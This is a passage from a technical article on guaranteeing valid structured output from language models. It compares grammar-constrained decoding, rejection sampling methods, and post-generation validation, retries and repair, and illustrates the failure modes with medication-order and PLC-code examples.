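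*Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that steers output to a valid ending before it runs out of room. Before generation starts, the program calculates an upper bound on the distance to a valid ending for different parser states. During generation, it uses these bounds to discard continuations that wouldn't leave enough room to finish. Every output it delivers conforms to the grammar. In a safety-critical file, though, a forced ending could do more harm than a broken one. If a patient takes five medications and the list closes after the third, the file will pass a structural check that would have caught a file that broke off.

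A model can also reach a dead end with plenty of tokens left, because tokens do not always match the units of the grammar. For example, a format may require a single `]` at the end when the vocabulary contains `]}` but no `]` alone. An engine that checks only characters would accept the text so far, although the model has no token to finish it. Bhat and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every character is also a token.

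Endless whitespace is a more common problem. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between items, so a model can keep writing newlines forever without breaking a rule. OpenAI warns that this can happen in its older JSON mode if the prompt does not ask for JSON, and that the request may then run until it reaches the token limit. The service returns an error if the word "JSON" does not appear anywhere in the conversation. The newer schema mode may have the same problem. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI gpt-5-mini with_structured_output returns malformed JSON filled with whitespace*, describes responses that began with a correct field and continued with tens of thousands of blank characters. This is one user's report, but Together AI's *Troubleshooting structured output generation* (2025) also lists repeated newlines, unterminated strings and incomplete structures as common symptoms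 of structured output problems.

An engine can prevent endless blanks with a grammar that forbids or limits optional whitespace. The Lean proof would not cover such a grammar, because it assumes that the parser ignores any amount of whitespace anywhere. A team therefore has to choose between the proved behaviour and this protection, or build the protection into other software.

### Exceptions the providers describe

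OpenAI and Anthropic both publish exceptions to their promises of valid output. Customers can detect most of these exceptions, but not all.

| Event | What the customer's software can see |
|---|---|
| The model refuses for safety reasons | A stop reason of "refusal" (Anthropic) or a separate refusal field (OpenAI) |
| The output reaches its length limit | A stop reason or status that identifies the limit (both) |
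| A content filter interrupts the output | A finish reason of "content_filter" (OpenAI) |
| The output reaches a stop word that the customer had set | The same "stop" as for a complete file (OpenAI) |
| A value from a fixed list has the wrong capital letters | A normal ending with no error (Anthropic) |

When Claude refuses a request, Anthropic's API still returns a success status code, and the refusal message takes precedence over the schema. A program that checks only the status code could pass the refusal to a hospital system as if it were an order.

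The guarantee has an easily missed exception for capitalisation. In Anthropic's example, a schema allows the value "Conversation topic 3", but Claude may write "Conversation Topic 3". Anthropic advises customers to ignore capitalisation when comparing such values. That is simple in new software, but an older receiving program may compare the exact text and treat the value as unknown.

Anthropic's grammar constraint also covers only Claude's direct answer, not its reasoning or its calls to software tools. Customers who want valid tool calls have to turn on a separate setting.

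### Masks that the server never applies

Sometimes the server does not apply the mask, even though the schema compiles and the engine works. This is more likely with models that reason before they answer, because the server has to detect where the reasoning ends and apply the mask only from that point.

Contributors to vLLM, a program for running models, have reported three faults of this kind, each with a proposed repair. CatherineSue found that, for one type of constraint, vLLM searched only the prompt, not the model's output, for the marker that ends the reasoning. It never found the marker, so it left the mask off for the entire response. oneraghavan (2026) found that when two features that speed up generation were both switched on, vLLM could miss the marker and then never apply the JSON grammar. will-deines (2026) reported that one of vLLM's interfaces silently ignored requests for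 plain JSON.

Hosted services have had similar failures. According to OpenAI's *Invalid Structured Outputs with gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 models* (2024), some customers received output that violated their schemas for almost 50 hours in December 2024. The notice does not give the cause or the number of affected files. In the Google developer forum thread *Structured output not working via the OpenAI compatible layer*, several users complained that Gemini had begun returning output that violated their schemas in late October 2025. One posted a response that had a "story" field where the schema required "answer" and that ended with a normal "stop". Another said the problem was intermittent. A later reply announced improvements and asked users to try again. Such posts show that failures occur, but not how often.

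When a server runs without the mask, the failure rate returns to that of the unconstrained model. At the 3.5% that Verma measured for the best model, a system that writes ten million files a year would produce about 2,000 invalid files in 50 hours without the mask. That is one in 5,000 of the year's files, even if the mask worked perfectly the rest of the time. A test run the week before would not have detected the problem.

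### What an engineer can claim

A safety engineer who runs the model and the engine could truthfully claim, "Every response that ends with the end symbol conforms to this grammar, provided that this version of the engine computes its masks correctly and the server applies a mask at every token of the answer." The engineer needs separate evidence for each condition. The claim is about the grammar rather than the schema because the schema may contain rules that the grammar lacks.

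| Condition | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The grammar is as strict as the schema | A list of the keywords the engine enforces, and tests with files known to be invalid |
| The masks are correct | A proof that covers this engine and this format, or extensive tests |
| The server applies every mask | Test requests under the exact production settings |
| The file is complete | The stop reason of each response, with no custom stop words |

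The first condition is fairly easy to test because an engineer can do what Cao and colleagues did and feed invalid files directly to the engine, without running a model. Tests on the schema that the plant or hospital uses are far more informative than XGrammar's results on 305 schemas from other sources.

The engineer can test the third condition by prompting the model for an answer that the schema forbids. If the prompt asks for "yes" and the schema permits only "K7Q", a reply of "yes" shows that the mask is off. The engineer has to repeat the test after every change of settings, because the fault that oneraghavan found appeared only with a particular combination of them.

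If an engineer is 95% confident in each of the four conditions, their confidence that all four hold could be as low as 80%. In this worst case, no two conditions fail together, so the four 5% chances of failure add up to 20%.

A customer of a hosted model can claim less, because the provider chooses the engine and can change it without notice, so the customer has no fixed version to examine. The customer can report the provider's promise and its published exceptions, and add a test result, such as 3,000 valid files in a row last month. The test result supports a probabilistic guarantee as long as the service and the requests stay the same.

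In both cases, the engineer should state separately how often a request ends with no usable file, because a claim about completed responses does not cover truncated output or refusals. If the safety case requires that no invalid file ever reaches the machine, the engineer cannot rely on the mask alone and will also need an independent validator to check each file after generation.

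## What restricted decoding does to the content

Even a mask that works perfectly can affect a file's content, because it changes the probabilities of the tokens it allows. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether this makes the content worse. Most of the loss seems to occur when a model has to reason inside the required format, and letting it reason freely first recovers most of it. The mask itself can improve or worsen the content, depending on what the model would have written without it.

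### The 2024 finding

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now long out of date. It compared answers in free text with answers produced under format instructions in the prompt and answers produced in JSON mode, which ensures only that the output parses. On reasoning tasks, such as school maths problems and joining the last letters of several names, scores generally fell as the restrictions became stricter.

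Part of the drop came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning. A model cannot revise what it has already written, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. A schema that puts the reasoning first avoids this. When Tam and colleagues tried OpenAI's newer schema mode, GPT-4o mini scored 91.7% on the maths problems, compared with 94.6% in free text, and did slightly better on the last-letter task than it did in free text.

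Restrictions also helped on some tasks. In a medical test with 49 possible diagnoses, JSON mode clearly improved the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

### The prompt or the mask

A format requirement can affect the content in two ways. Asking for JSON in the prompt changes how the model writes, even without a mask, and the mask limits which tokens it can choose. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured the two effects separately in *The Format Tax* (2026). Across six open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when they wrote JSON.

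In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) mostly requested JSON through the prompt and found that the loss in accuracy depends on how close a model is to its limits. On hard competition maths, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Much of Haiku's loss came from long answers running out of tokens, which may explain why Lee and colleagues saw no loss in the same model. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with enough tokens to finish. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder problems, a net loss of seven correct answers out of 133.

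Accuracy fell most, from 60% to 10%, when Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a call to a software tool, which left it no room to reason.

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most of the loss to the mask. They gave six open models 500 maths problems. The first three results columns count every correct answer, whatever its format. The last column, from the paper's main results, counts only correct answers that are also valid JSON.

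| Model size (parameters) | Plain prompt | JSON prompt | JSON prompt and mask | JSON prompt, valid output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 40.4% |
| 8 billion | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 27.0% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 47.0% |

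Adding the mask lowered scores by 9 to 28 points. But the last two columns are almost the same, so most of the correct answers lost under the mask were probably in output that a strict parser would have rejected anyway. The models could solve these problems when they broke the format, most likely because they reasoned outside it. On easier maths problems, the largest model did about five points worse with the mask than with the prompt alone, even when only valid output counted.

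Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned decoding, which has two steps:

1. The model writes a draft in free text, with no mask.
2. The same model, or a smaller one, reads the draft and writes the final file under the mask.

The mask still covers the whole file, so the structural guarantee is unchanged. The one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. Average accuracy across all six models and four sets of problems rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

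One of their examples shows why the draft helps. The problem is to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, and the schema has a single field for the answer. Under the mask alone, the model wrote 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1. With a draft, it wrote 14, the correct answer.

Lee and colleagues disagree about the cause but found that a similar fix works. They had each open model answer in free text and then reformat its answer, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. The extra step roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11. Anthropic's service does not apply the grammar to the model's reasoning, so customers can get this benefit without a second request.

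### A proof in defence of the mask

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies often compared different prompts and output formats. It proves that a mask cannot make the correct answer less likely under matched conditions.

Let Pr(*y*) be the probability that the model writes a particular valid output *y* without a mask, and let q(*y*) be its probability with one. At each step *t* along the way to *y*, let *Z*_t be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens. Renormalising divides by *Z*_t at every step, so over the whole output:

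q(y) = Pr(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each *Z* is at most 1, so q(*y*) is at least as large as Pr(*y*). It is larger whenever the mask removes a token with nonzero probability at any step in generating *y*.

Suppose a model filling in the frequency field of a medication order gives "BID" a probability of 60%, "BD" 30% and "QD" 10%, and that BID is correct. The mask removes "BD", which leaves 70% of the probability, so BID rises to 60/70, or about 86%. But QD, which means once a day, also rises, from 10% to about 14%. The formula applies to every valid output, so a mask can also make a wrong answer more likely if that answer is valid.

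The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask.
- The mask allows the correct answer.
- At every step, the mask leaves at least one token that the model might choose.
- A correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

The first assumption rules out the main problem in the earlier studies, which was that the format changed the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also consider masks that restrict the reasoning itself and conclude that these can help or hurt.

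The experiments compared masked and unmasked output from the same prompts, using eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They separated format constraints, which allow any text as the answer, from validity constraints, which also use something known about the answer. The largest gain from a validity constraint was 17.4 percentage points, on a task where Llama 3 8B had to join the last letters of four names. The model scored 53.6% both without a mask and with a format constraint, and 71.0% when the mask required exactly four letters. In one case, the model listed o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya", and the constraint made it add the missing letter.

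Most of the evidence for gains of this kind comes from the last-letter task, where the answer's length is known in advance. A hospital could restrict output to a list of drug codes in the same way, but it would rarely know as much about the right answer. Some of the paper's other gains come from strict scoring, which counted JSON generated without masking as a failure if it was wrapped in backticks.

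An experiment in Ray's *The Constraint Tax* (2026) seems to contradict the proof. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When JSON was requested only in the prompt, all the entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. When a mask enforced the same schema, all were still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Of the 104 incorrect entries, 102 were wrong only in the length of the meeting. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

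A sound and complete mask should not cause such a drop if everything else stays the same. The unmasked model wrote correct, valid entries 91.5% of the time, and by the formula above, the mask can only make those entries more likely. Something else must have differed. The engine may have blocked valid entries with a different field order or spacing, or the two runs may have used different settings. Fixing the field order caused a similar drop in the tests by Cao and colleagues. A team can check for this problem by running the same requests with the mask on and off and comparing the values as well as the structure.

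### When discarding works better than masking

The proof compares masking with accepting whatever the model writes. But masking can do much worse than letting the model write freely, discarding invalid outputs and trying again.

Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of the outputs that start with A are valid, while all of those that start with B are. Without a mask, 0.9% of all outputs are valid and start with A, 10% are valid and start with B, and the other 89.1% are invalid.

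| Method | Delivered outputs that start with A | Delivered outputs that start with B |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 90% | 10% |
| Discarding invalid outputs | 8.3% | 91.7% |

The mask allows both A and B at the first step because each can lead to a valid ending, regardless of how likely that ending is. After A, the mask forces a continuation that the model would otherwise produce only 1% of the time. The *Z* values after A therefore multiply to 0.01, so masking makes valid outputs that start with A 100 times as likely and leaves those that start with B unchanged. Discarding invalid outputs keeps the original ratio of 0.9 to 10 between valid outputs that start with A and those that start with B, so B makes up 10/10.9 of the delivered outputs, or about 92%.

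If B is correct, masking gives the right answer 10% of the time and discarding gives it 92% of the time. If A is correct, the figures are 90% and 8%. The better method depends on why the model rarely finishes A validly. If the model only adds stray backticks, masking fixes a superficial fault. But A might be the start of a dose that the model would otherwise give in mg/kg/hour, a unit the schema does not allow. Masking then hides the invalid ending that would have shown that A does not fit the schema.

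Masking can also prevent the model from finishing. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that keep opening brackets, because each new bracket is legal, and never complete a valid output.

### Sampling methods that correct the distortion

To remove the distortion, the software would multiply the probability of each allowed token by the chance that the model, without restrictions, would then produce a valid output. In the example, A gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. After normalization, these become 8.3% and 91.7%, the same as when invalid outputs are discarded. But calculating that chance exactly means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes as intractable.

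Discarding invalid outputs gives the right proportions without this calculation, but it can take many attempts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), by Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, reports one case in which only 2 of 500 outputs from an eight-billion-parameter model were valid.

Parys and colleagues reduce the number of attempts with a method called CARS. After each attempt, the software records the beginnings that cannot lead to a valid output and removes their probability from later attempts. It does the same for every other token that a mask would have blocked during the attempt. In their example, a model should write a sum of zeros and ones but writes `0++`. Recording only that beginning removes 9% of the model's total probability. CARS also rules out other invalid beginnings, such as a plus sign, and removes 63%.

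CARS delivers only valid outputs and follows the model's own probabilities exactly. On some test-generation tasks, it rejected 70% to 95% of attempts after 100 samples, while a simpler version still rejected more than 99% after 1,000. The probabilities CARS records apply to a single prompt, so it suits tasks that need many outputs from the same prompt. A hospital that writes one order per patient would benefit less.

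Other methods produce a series of valid candidates and gradually adjust how often each appears. They include Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes changes to an output, and sequential Monte Carlo, which develops several outputs in parallel. Parys and colleagues point out that these methods reach the right proportions only in the limit. Early outputs can be heavily biased, and there is no clear rule for when to stop.

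*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SHIM, a small program trained to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the candidate token and the state of the lexer and parser, which the masking engine already tracks. Training requires 1,000 sample outputs for each grammar. SHIM uses the estimate to adjust the scores of the tokens that the mask allows. It never restores a blocked token, so it keeps the mask's guarantee, but it only approximates the right proportions.

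On 14 small grammars, the lighter version of SHIM took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking alone and 16.6 for ASAp, an earlier method that learns from repeated samples. It matched the model's own distribution better than masking did on 12 of the 14 grammars. On four database-query tasks, it took 4.8 seconds, compared with 3.9 for masking and 80 for ASAp. On one of those four tasks, it was further from the model's distribution than masking was.

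| Method | Follows the model's own proportions | Delivers only valid outputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | No | Yes | Short delay per token |
| Discarding | Exactly | Yes | Possibly hundreds of attempts |
| CARS | Exactly | Yes | Repeated attempts, fewer over time |
| Monte Carlo methods | Only in the limit | Yes, if they start from masked outputs | Many samples |
| SHIM | Approximately | Yes | Training for each grammar |

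As with masking, the guarantee in the third column depends on a correct grammar and a correct validity check. Discarding and CARS have no fixed limit on the number of attempts, so a system with a deadline may get no output in time. All these methods follow the model's own probabilities, so if the model assigns a high probability to a wrong value, a better sampler will still tend to return it.

### Forced answers and room to abstain

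A model that lacks the information for a field may leave it out, write "unknown" or explain the problem. If the schema allows none of these, the mask blocks them and the model has to supply a value. A validator would have rejected the incomplete file, but it will accept the invented value.

Ray's main experiment shows how many visible failures can become hidden ones. Three models, each with fewer than two billion parameters, produced 3,000 outputs with each method on tasks that were mostly too hard for them.

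| Result | JSON prompt | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | 0% |

The mask removed the invalid outputs but did not produce more usable correct answers. A validator would have stopped 38.5% of the outputs produced with the prompt alone, but almost none of those produced with the mask. With the mask, nearly nine in ten of the files that reached the next program would have been wrong. Stronger models would make fewer errors, but a validator still could not catch the rest.

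A forced answer may not even be plausible. Lee and colleagues found that when a mask required XML, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes filled the answer field with "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its accuracy on maths problems fell to 29.5%, while an older model scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model to produce structured output mainly in JSON.

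In a small test, Nguyen and colleagues prompted four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask that allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The models usually chose a substitute with the right meaning, but they could not indicate that the mask had blocked the requested label.

A schema can avoid forced answers by including a way to abstain. Ray's calendar schema required a meeting length of at least one minute, so a request that did not mention a length would have led to an invented one. This rule also allows an empty value:

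```json
{"duration_minutes": {"type": ["integer", "null"], "minimum": 1}}
```

The model can now write null when the length is missing. A calendar or hospital system may not accept null, so the software between the model and that system has to hold the file and ask a person for the missing value. It must not replace null with a default, because that would reintroduce the silent error.

The schema could instead offer two complete forms, one for a finished order and one for a request for review with a reason. If the file begins with a status field and the model writes "complete", the mask then blocks the review form, even if the dose turns out to be missing. Allowing null in each uncertain field postpones the decision until the model reaches that field. A free-text draft written first also helps, because it can reveal the missing dose before the model chooses a form.

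Allowing a null value does not ensure that a model will use it when the dose is missing. Developers can test this by removing the dose from a set of sample requests and counting how often the model invents one. They should also count how often it returns null when the dose is present, since each unnecessary null delays an order.

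## How checking after generation works

Post-hoc checking leaves the model free to write anything, including an explanation of why it cannot fill in a field. The process has four steps:

1. The model generates a complete file.
2. A parser turns the text into data or reports where the text stops being well formed.
3. A validator compares the data with the schema and applies any rules that the schema cannot express.
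4. The software accepts the file, returns the error to the model for another attempt, repairs the file itself, or refuses it.

A file that fails one check usually doesn't reach the next, so the first error can hide others. If a model wraps its answer in backticks, the parser rejects the text before any program can detect that a field is also too long.

### What Verma measured

The best evidence on this process comes from Verma, who tested prompting without constrained decoding. Nine models answered questions from two public datasets by identifying the people, places and other things in each question, gathering facts about them and then writing an answer. Each of these three steps had its own schema. If the output failed validation, the software returned the error to the model, which could try again up to three times.

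Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed (28.2%). Claude Haiku 4.5 alone accounted for 878 of the failures, and without it the rate was 9.3%.

| Visible fault | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answer wrapped in backticks | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text outside a length limit | 263 | 23.4% |
| Text in the wrong pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Copy of the schema instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Other | 18 | 1.6% |

Some of the answers that failed these checks were reasonable. For example, one schema required every identifier to start with a letter, but a GPT-5.6 model wrote `888_7th_avenue` for an entity whose name was a street address.

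Removing the backticks made only 48.0% of the wrapped outputs valid, and the rest had a second fault. The valid share was 90% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 45% for Haiku.

Hidden faults also weaken retries. When the parser rejects a wrapped answer, the error message says only that the text is not valid JSON. About a third of the 1,101 retry messages mentioned only this problem when the output also broke the schema. Verma's totals show how Haiku progressed through its four attempts:

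| Attempt | Outputs | Valid | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 475 | 0 | 475 |
| Second | 475 | 240 | 235 |
| Third | 235 | 91 | 144 |
| Fourth | 144 | 120 | 24 |

Every first attempt contained backticks, and so did 165 of the second attempts. From the third attempt on, every failure was a length violation. The model therefore received a message naming the length limit after each of the 144 failed third attempts, and 120 of the next attempts passed. In the 24 cases that ran out of attempts, the same field was too long on every attempt, but in 23 of them the model had received only one message about it.

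Verma suggests removing the backticks before writing the error message, so that the first message the model receives describes the underlying fault. The study did not test this change, and it had no comparison group that retried without error messages.

### The arithmetic of retries

Let *q* be the chance that one attempt fails. If attempts are independent and *q* stays the same, then:

P(all k attempts fail) = q^k

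mean number of attempts until one succeeds = 1 / (1 − q)

With a failure chance of 10%, four attempts would all fail once in 10,000 requests, and the average request would need 1.11 attempts.

These formulas are too optimistic when some requests are harder than others. Suppose 2% of requests fail every time and the rest fail about 8.2% of the time. The average failure rate is still 10%, but after four attempts about 2% of requests have no valid file, which is 200 times the predicted 0.01%. More attempts would barely reduce that share, and the mean number of attempts is infinite because some requests never succeed.

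*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured success rates for each problem give 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. These failures were wrong answers, but the same calculation applies to invalid files.

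Switching to another model may not help with hard requests. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the problems that Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B could solve. Formatting errors differ more between models. In Verma's tests, most of GPT-4o's failures were copies of the schema, which Haiku never returned, while GPT-4o never used backticks. A second model is therefore more likely to succeed when the first made a formatting error than when the request itself is hard.

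### Invalid files that pass the check

Retry formulas measure how often a file is missing. For safety, it matters more how often the model writes an invalid file and the validator accepts it. If *q* is the chance that the model writes an invalid file and *m* is the chance that the validator misses it, the chance of both happening on a single attempt is *q* × *m*.

Retrying does not lower *m*, and each new attempt is another opportunity for an invalid file to get through. Let *c* = *q*(1 − *m*) be the chance that the validator rejects an attempt, and assume that it never rejects a valid file. Iyengar's formula for selecting answers with a fallible checker then gives:

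P(invalid file accepted within k attempts) = q × m × (1 − c^k) / (1 − c)

The table shows results per million requests for a validator that misses one invalid file in 1,000. The first and last rows use the failure rates of the best and worst models in Verma's tests, and all rows assume independent attempts.

| Failure chance per attempt | No file after 1 attempt | No file after 4 attempts | Invalid file accepted, 1 attempt | Invalid file accepted, up to 4 attempts |
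|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 35,000 | 1 or 2 | 35 | 36 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 111 |
| 66.1% | 660,000 | 190,000 | 661 | 1,576 |

Retries nearly eliminate missing files and add almost no risk when the model is good, but with a poor model they more than double the number of invalid files that pass the check. A better model or a mask reduces both problems by lowering the failure rate per attempt.

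*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes a general argument about repeated attempts, using computer programs that models rewrote until they passed a limited set of tests. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and their accepted programs were more likely to be wrong. Once the harm from wrong programs was counted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and could be zero for a weak model, even if attempts cost nothing.

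A good structural validator misses few structural errors but can miss many errors in content. For example, a schema accepts any wrong dose that has the right type and falls within the permitted range, so retrying until the output is valid does not select for the right dose.

### Repair can change the meaning

Software can also repair a rejected file without asking the model again. Removing backticks is safe because it leaves the data unchanged, but other repairs involve guessing.

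Paul, King and Shokri (2026), in *RepairFormer*, start from this file, which is missing a colon after "status":

```json
{"id": 17, "status" "active"}
```

A repair program can fix `{"id": 17, "status" "active"}` by inserting the missing colon or by deleting the damaged field, which leaves `{"id": 17}`. Both results are valid JSON, but the second has lost the status. If the receiving program treats a missing status as inactive, the second repair reverses the record's meaning.

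Paul and colleagues trained a model to make repairs and compared it with three other tools on files that earlier researchers had deliberately damaged. DDMax deletes fragments until the parser accepts the rest. εRepair searches for characters to insert, delete or replace. ANTLR uses grammars to build parsers that can recover from small local errors.

| Tool | Files made valid | Content recovered in repaired files |
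|---|---|---|
| DDMax | 98% | 81% |
| εRepair | 97% | 92% |
| ANTLR | 49% | 90% |
| RepairFormer | 88% | 94% |

The tool that made the most files valid also lost the most content. The measure of recovery is lenient because it counts the single-character edits between the repaired file and the original. If a repair changed a dose of 500 to 50 in a file of 1,000 characters, it would still score 99.9%. A language model's output usually has no intact original to compare the repair against.

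Repairs that follow a schema can add data the model never produced. According to its PyPI documentation, *json_repair*, a Python library that repairs JSON from language models, has a "salvage" mode that can fill a missing required field with the first value the schema permits. In the medication order's schema, the first permitted frequency is QD (once a day). If the model left the frequency out, this mode could enter QD, and a patient who needs a drug twice a day would get it once. It also drops list items it cannot repair, so an order with "N/A" as its dose could disappear from the list.

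A validator will not catch these changes, because the repair tool's output has the form that the validator checks for. A safety analysis should therefore treat a repair step that can change values as another possible source of errors, alongside the generator. In a high-risk system, the software should make only repairs that leave every value unchanged, and send anything else back to the model or to a person. The library has a strict mode that reports problems such as missing colons instead of repairing them, but users cannot combine it with schema-guided repair.

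### Compiler feedback for industrial control code

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are industrial computers that run machines and production lines. Engineers often program them in Structured Text, a language similar to Pascal. Before a program can run, a compiler checks its grammar, types and names and reports each error with its location, which makes the compiler a useful validator for a retry loop.

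*AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) connects a language model to the compilers of two PLC platforms, Siemens TIA Portal and CODESYS. The model first corrects faulty declarations, since one undeclared name can cause many later errors. It then replaces only the faulty parts of the program, for up to three rounds. A task cost $0.13 on average and took 52 seconds.

Later systems also run the program. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model test its code with simulated inputs. CycleGen, the system in *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), writes five versions of each program, tries once to repair any that fail to compile, and chooses among the versions using tests written by the same model.

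| System and test | Compiled without the loop | Compiled with the loop | Result when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPLC, Siemens library | 66% | 93% | Not tested |
| AutoPLC, CODESYS library | 85% | 93% | 35 of 71 programs passed all tests |
| SemaPLC, one model | 71% | 83% | 44 out of 100 for matching outputs |
| CycleGen, eight models | 85% | 95% | 83% matched the reference program |

The SemaPLC row shows the effect of adding compiler feedback alone. With runtime tests as well, the score for matching outputs rose to 54, while the share of programs that compiled rose only to 85%. CycleGen's gain comes partly from having five versions to choose from. The tasks and scoring differ too much to rank the systems, but in all three, many programs that compiled did not behave correctly, and proving how a program behaves requires different methods.

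More rounds of repair do not always help. Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC with GPT-4o and ran it on their own 301 tasks. Allowing one repair per check raised the share of correct programs from 32% to 46%. Allowing a second repair fixed three programs but broke three others, so the total did not change.

Compiler feedback can also improve the model itself. In *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback*, Haag, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) used a compiler and a second language model to judge a model's programs during training. The share of programs that compiled rose from 7% to about 70%. A model trained this way needs fewer retries, but its programs still need checking.

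### How far to trust the validator

If the software accepts only files that pass validation, the structural guarantee depends on the validator, which is easier to examine than the model because it is ordinary code.

Checking after generation can accept faulty output or reject correct output. In the test with GPT-4o, SemaPLC's own checks accepted 75 programs, six of which failed when Chen and colleagues compared them with reference programs. The checks also rejected 42 of the 138 programs that passed that comparison. These checks tested behaviour, which is much harder to check correctly than structure.

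The rules themselves can be faulty. Engineers who reviewed a public set of 117 PLC tasks for Tu and colleagues found defective checks in 43 of them. A validator that applied those checks perfectly would still have given wrong verdicts.

A formally verified parser removes one source of error because it comes with a computer-checked proof that it accepts exactly the texts the grammar allows. The proof should also cover the data the parser returns, because a parser could correctly accept `500` but return `50`. Verified parsers exist for the C programming language and for some network formats.

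The checker that Bhat and colleagues proved correct for constrained decoding could also test finished files, within the limits of their proof. Software would pass it the file one token at a time and accept the file if the checker allowed every token and then the end symbol. A team that already used the checker as a mask during generation would get little independent checking from using it again as the validator. Proving a parser correct also does not show that its grammar suits the receiving program, and a mismatch of that kind was the problem with CrowdStrike's validator.

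A second validator can catch invalid files that the first misses. If each misses one invalid file in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. If they miss exactly the same files, the second adds nothing. In Cao and colleagues' audit of XGrammar, one validator accepted 20 invalid texts that the other rejected, so adding the second would have helped a system that relied on the first alone. Using two validators also causes more false alarms, because the software rejects a file if either validator does.

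A language model is a poor choice for the second validator if the first is also a language model. In a set of maths answers that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of eight models. A conventional program written by another team, with different libraries, is more likely to make different mistakes, which the aviation rules for checkers also reflect.

### When the validator and the reader disagree

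A validator can work exactly as its developers intended and still approve a file that the receiving program reads differently. Consider this entry from a medication order:

```json
{"medication": "m1", "dose": 5, "dose": 50}
```

The JSON standard advises against repeating a field name but does not forbid it. Some parsers keep the first value and others the last. For example, a file might give the dose first as 5 and then as 50, when the schema allows at most 10. If the validator keeps the first value, it will accept the file. If the hospital's system keeps the last, it will record a dose of 50. The schema cannot detect the repetition because the parser has already discarded one of the values.

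Lenient settings cause similar problems. The validator in Verma's study used its default mode, which converts types where it can and ignores extra fields. It would convert the text `"500"` to the number 500 and accept it. If the software then forwards the original file, the receiving program still gets text and may reject or misread it.

Disagreement can also cause unnecessary rejections. Yang and colleagues found that MATIEC, an open-source checker for PLC code, sometimes flagged correct programs as faulty. This gave the model misleading feedback, which could have led it to break working code. They recommend using the vendor's compiler instead, which removes most of the disagreement because the vendor's own tools will process the program.

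For data files, the software can write a new file from the data the validator read, and send only that file. The new file contains each field once, with the type the validator read. The software should then validate the new file too, since the code that writes it may have faults.

The system must deliver the same file that passed the checks. SemaPLC discards all earlier check results whenever the model edits the program, even if the change is small. Before delivery, it compares the program's digital fingerprint with that of the last version that compiled.

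### When every attempt fails

A retry loop needs a limit. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (2025) describes a loop for Mitsubishi controllers that stops when the code compiles, the compiler's server takes too long to respond, or the budget runs out. SemaPLC allows two repairs per check, and editing the program does not reset the count.

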